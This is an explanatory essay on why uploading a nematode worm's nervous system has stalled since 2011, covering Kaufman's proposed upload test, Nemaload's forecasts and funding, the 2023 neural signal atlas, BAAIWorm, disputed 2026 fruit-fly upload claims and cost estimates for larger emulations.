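Late in 2014, news outlets announced that scientists had uploaded a worm. Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, had connected a software version of the worm's neural network to a Lego robot. According to Smithsonian magazine's *We’ve Put a Worm’s Mind in a Lego Robot’s Body*, a sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose neurons, and left and right motors replaced the motor neurons along its sides. Although nobody had programmed these responses individually, the robot stopped when something stimulated its nose, moved forwards or back when someone triggered its touch sensors, and advanced when its food sensor was active.

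Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that nobody knew how to read synaptic weights from a real worm. Busbice appeared to have set every weight to +1 or −1, and Kaufman guessed that the signs came from the Hiroshima project, whose genetic algorithm had found values that happened to work. Because these values were fixed and generic, the robot could not learn and was not a copy of any particular worm. A commenter added that basic links between sensors and motors can produce behaviour as simple as the robot's.

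Kaufman then proposed a test that an upload should pass. Real worms can learn to associate a certain temperature with food. Experimenters would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, then scan the worms and run the copies. Kaufman would consider it good progress if each copy responded as its original had, and he also wanted to see the copies learn new things.

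The second group of worms, trained to avoid warmth, makes the test hard to pass by accident. A modeller could tune a generic worm model to seek warmth, and it would match any worm trained to do the same. But it could not also match the second group unless the scans had captured whatever differed between the two groups.

Half of the experiment is already practical. Experimenters have trained worms to react to a smell, frozen them, revived them and found that they still reacted, so the memory must lie in something stable enough to survive freezing. Finding that memory in a scan is harder. Commenters on Kaufman's post pointed out that one number probably can't describe a synapse and that neuropeptides may matter too. If so, even a perfect reading of the weights could fail the test. Neuroscientists are divided about whether memories can be recovered this way at all. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues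 asked them how likely it was that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories, given a detailed map of its brain and recordings only from other members of its species. The median answer was 40 per cent. It rose to 62 per cent if researchers could also record from the same animal before preserving its brain.

The test became relevant again in March 2026, when Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced a second supposed upload. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a version of the 2024 fly model connected to a simulated body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body came with its own controllers for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only chose between them through a few hand-picked neurons. A short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise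 walk would have looked much the same on video. Kaufman's test would expose such a script, because the simulated fly would behave the same way whatever the original animal had learned.

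## Whether the worm stalled through difficulty or neglect

In October 2021 niconiconi, a user of the forum LessWrong, reviewed the ten years since Kaufman's survey in a post also titled *Whole Brain Emulation*, with the subtitle "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years". The post covered OpenWorm and Nemaload, two projects that had looked promising in 2011. In Nemaload, the neuroscientist David Dalrymple tried to measure and upload a living worm's nervous system. Finding no significant progress in either project, niconiconi repeated Kaufman's estimate of "probably hundreds of years" and asked what the unsolvable difficulties were.

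Commenters suggested that the question was the wrong one, and niconiconi added three updates to the post. In the first, niconiconi blamed a shortage of recording technology and money. The second relayed an account of a 2020 talk in which Dalrymple reportedly said that the necessary technology could exist but that nobody was interested in it. The third linked to Dalrymple's own reply, which niconiconi summarised as saying that the field had been understudied and underfunded. The title stayed the same, but the updated post attributed much of the delay to neglect. niconiconi later explained that the post was meant as a request for information, not a forecast.

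Readers also objected that the 2021 post treated simulating a typical worm and uploading a particular one as the same problem. More money might solve the first long before the second, because a model of a typical worm can combine data from thousands of animals.

### Nemaload's method and forecasts

Dalrymple thought OpenWorm had the wrong kind of data. As Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* explains, OpenWorm relied largely on data from dead worms, while Nemaload would use living ones. Nemaload's main tool was optogenetics, which controls genetically altered neurons with light. An automated device would excite one neuron, record how the others responded, and pass the result to a statistical model, which would choose the next neuron to disturb. After thousands of trials, the model would have learned how the neurons affect one another. Worms suit this method because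 they are transparent, almost genetically identical and easy to alter, although their bodies bend light like a cylindrical lens.

In 2011 Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. When another user asked for a more precise forecast, he gave a 76 per cent chance that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8 per cent chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020. The user replied with links to two entries on PredictionBook, a website for tracking predictions, and a later reader noted that both had resolved as wrong. So niconiconi is mistaken in saying that nobody recorded the forecasts there.

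Dalrymple's forecasts gave a 24 per cent chance of missing the 2014 date and a 0.2 per cent chance of missing the 2020 date as well. They therefore implied that if he missed the first, his chance of missing the second was 0.2/24, or less than 1 per cent. One reader asked to bet against him at those odds. Dalrymple conceded that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but said that knowing about it did not make it go away.

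He also explained that the 0.2 per cent consisted of 0.04 per cent for an event that disrupted neuroscience or civilisation and 0.16 per cent for the worm being so difficult that it took eight years. He allowed nothing for the project running out of money. He left in 2012, although OpenWorm's history of the field lists the project as running until October 2013.

### Money, careers and missing tools

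In his 2021 reply, Dalrymple said that completing Nemaload would have cost about $1 million and that it had received hundreds of thousands at most. From 2014 to 2017, almost no one worked on the goal. Other laboratories had since become much better at recording the worm's whole nervous system, but he had found no publication that combined such recordings with controlled stimulation of individual cells, which he considered necessary for a working model.

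Dalrymple gave three reasons why academics avoid such a project:

- **It needs advances in several fields at once.** An academic can more safely take on a project that requires progress only in their own specialism. Nemaload needed new genetics, optics, computer vision and statistical modelling. Dalrymple thought this obstacle had shrunk since about 2018.
- **It offers little to publish along the way.** Even a complete upload would mostly confirm something neuroscientists already believe, that neural activity encodes learned behaviour. Half an upload would be worth much less than half as much.
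- **It has no obvious medical use.** Most funding for the life sciences is ultimately meant to treat disease.

Dalrymple had a personal stake in this explanation, since the alternative was that he had badly misjudged the problem, but other evidence supports him. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any animal's brain. They also note that no single laboratory has all the skills needed to simulate a worm, and that Stephen Larson of OpenWorm called in 2021 for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research" to bring those skills together.

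A lack of money makes the failure weaker evidence of difficulty, but still some evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2011 saw a 40 per cent chance that the worm was too hard to finish by 2020, and an independent 60 per cent chance that the money would run out. The chance of failing for at least one of these reasons was 1 − (0.6 × 0.4), or 76 per cent. After the failure, the probability that the worm was too hard should rise from 40 per cent to 0.40/0.76, or 53 per cent. If funding had been certain, the probability would have risen to 100 per cent.

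Also, $1 million would probably not have been enough in 2012, because much of the equipment did not exist yet. Asterisk calls the early failures "a problem of timing". The GCaMP6 proteins, which made calcium imaging much more sensitive, appeared between 2013 and 2015, and two microscopes fast enough to follow activity in three dimensions followed in 2014 and 2015. A colour-coding method that lets researchers tell the worm's neurons apart appeared in 2021. Sharma and colleagues did not describe a worm strain in which every neuron could be controlled and recorded with light, without the two signals interfering, until 2023. Nemaload needed something very similar. A better-funded project might have developed some of these tools sooner, but probably not within Dalrymple's budget. For comparison, Schons reports that a project to record and then map the brain of a single zebrafish larva has cost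 more than $10 million since 2019 and took hundreds of attempts.

Money is not sufficient either. In 2013 the European Union awarded about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the human brain but did not reach its goals. One reader of the 2021 post wondered what OpenWorm could have done with $50 million of that money.

### What the new measurements show

Two years after Dalrymple's reply, a group at Princeton published much of what he had found missing. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light, one at a time, and used calcium imaging to see how the others responded. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether the first excited or inhibited the second, how strongly, and with what timing. The worm's 302 neurons form 90,902 pairs (302 × 301, counting each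 direction separately), so the atlas covers about a quarter of them.

The signals did not travel as models based on the worm's anatomy had predicted. Using mutant worms, Randi and colleagues showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that pass between neurons outside synapses. Once the tools existed, a four-author paper could report the measurement, which suggests that the delay owed a lot to neglect and timing. But the worm also turned out to be harder to model than its wiring diagram implied.

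The atlas alone is not enough to build an emulation. It shows the total effect of one neuron on another, by whatever route, but not how several inputs combine. If two neurons are each too weak to trigger a third but can trigger it together, testing them one at a time would show no effect from either. Modellers can still check a simulation against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulated each neuron in a simulated circuit for crawling and compared the responses with the real ones.

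Recordings of behaving worms have also improved. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms. That is about half the nervous system, although Schons gives a lower figure for moving worms. Each recording lasted 16 minutes, less than a tenth of one per cent of a worm's two-week life.

More recordings would probably help. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on data from 284 worms to predict the neurons' activity. The predictions held for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds, and each doubling of the data divided the error by 1.57. From this, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, 30 times as many. The figure makes sense if predicting nine times as far requires an error nine times smaller,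 because five doublings multiply the data by 32 and divide the error by about 9.5. At 16 minutes per worm, that is about 2,240 hours of recording. A funder could pay for that, but the trend might not continue that far beyond the existing data. The networks also predict neural activity without modelling the worm's senses or behaviour, so longer predictions would not amount to an emulation.

The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which builds on OpenWorm's models of cells and the body. It connects sensing, neurons and movement in a closed loop, which OpenWorm did not do. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as real worms do. BAAIWorm includes 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and 14 types of ion channel, compared with four in OpenWorm's default model. Its builders checked five neurons against electrode recordings and used those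 five as templates for the rest.

They adjusted the synaptic weights, rather than measuring them, until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in real ones. The remaining mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. As with earlier fitted models, the match is weak evidence that the weights are right. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that the simulated worm also cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm. By 2024, researchers had made clear progress in simulating a typical worm but almost none in uploading a particular one.

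### Fly models and the claims of 2026

Wiring seems to predict more in the fruit fly than in the worm. One example is the whole-brain model by Shiu and colleagues. Another is Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system, which matched real recordings across dozens of experiments, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that findings from the worm may not apply to other animals, partly because the worm relies unusually heavily on signals other than those between neurons.

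These results do not support Eon Systems' claim to have uploaded a fly. Andregg, the company's chief executive, listed only four ingredients in its model: the connections, weights based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. None of them came from measuring how a particular fly's synapses worked. The model also left out the roughly 15,000 neurons in the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turn commands into leg movements.

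*The digital sphinx* tests this kind of demonstration by connecting a model based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly, then training the interface between them to produce the leg movements of a walking fly. A worm has no legs, so any skill at walking must come from the trained interface rather than the connectome. The Carboncopies foundation's *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for the field to agree on what counts as success before anyone announces it.

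### What optimists and sceptics now expect

Asterisk's 2025 essay argues that a worm simulation is finally possible, and proposes recording thousands of worms and using machine learning to find equations for every neuron and connection. Boyden and Körding want several kinds of data from each animal, and object that the existing datasets are too small and come from different worms. They would test their model by, for example, removing an ion channel from it and comparing the result with a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel. This is close to what Dalrymple wanted in 2011. Neither essay gives a date or a budget for the worm.

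Schons gives both for larger animals. The later estimates assume that the first step succeeds.

| Emulation | Cost | Date | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | about $100 million | within 3 to 8 years of 2026 | not stated |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

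At the far end of that range, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many individuals' data, so they would not be uploads.

These optimists are not independent of one another. Schons co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, as did Shiu, who built the fly model. The report also acknowledges help from Boyden, Körding and Andregg.

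Their plans also depend on inferring function from the brain's structure and chemistry, and more money for worm research would not guarantee that this works. Light reaches less than a millimetre into brain tissue, so nobody can record every neuron in a human brain as Nemaload hoped to do in a worm. Schons calls the inference approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Human emulation could therefore be slow even if neglect fully explains the worm's delay.

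Sceptics doubt that researchers can copy a brain they do not understand. In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave eight examples to explain his pessimism about uploading a brain without first reverse-engineering it. A reader of the 2021 post made the related point that averaging data from several working neurons may produce a model that does not work. Suppose a neuron behaves normally only if two of its conductances multiply to 4. One worm might have values of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Both averages are 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a model built from them would fail. This matters for plans to combine data from thousands of worms, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

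Learning may be harder still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes how neurons respond to signals, which biologists understand fairly well, from how synapses change over hours and days. Researchers would need to observe the same synapses repeatedly to study these slower changes, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. An emulation without the rules for synaptic change might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

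AI proofreading has already helped lower these estimates. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome could take 17 years and that human proofreading alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, partly because AI can do most of the proofreading. But he doubts AI will speed up the whole process as much, because researchers must still prepare and image physical tissue.

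The 2026 memo reaches a similar conclusion even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its author expects AGI to arrive first, probably within five to ten years. Human emulation would then take another 7 to 20 months if its steps were done one after another: 3 to 12 months to learn the rules that neurons follow, 2 to 4 to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 to scan a human brain. The author thinks investing in emulation before AGI is probably not worth the cost. If funders agree, the neglect Dalrymple described will continue.
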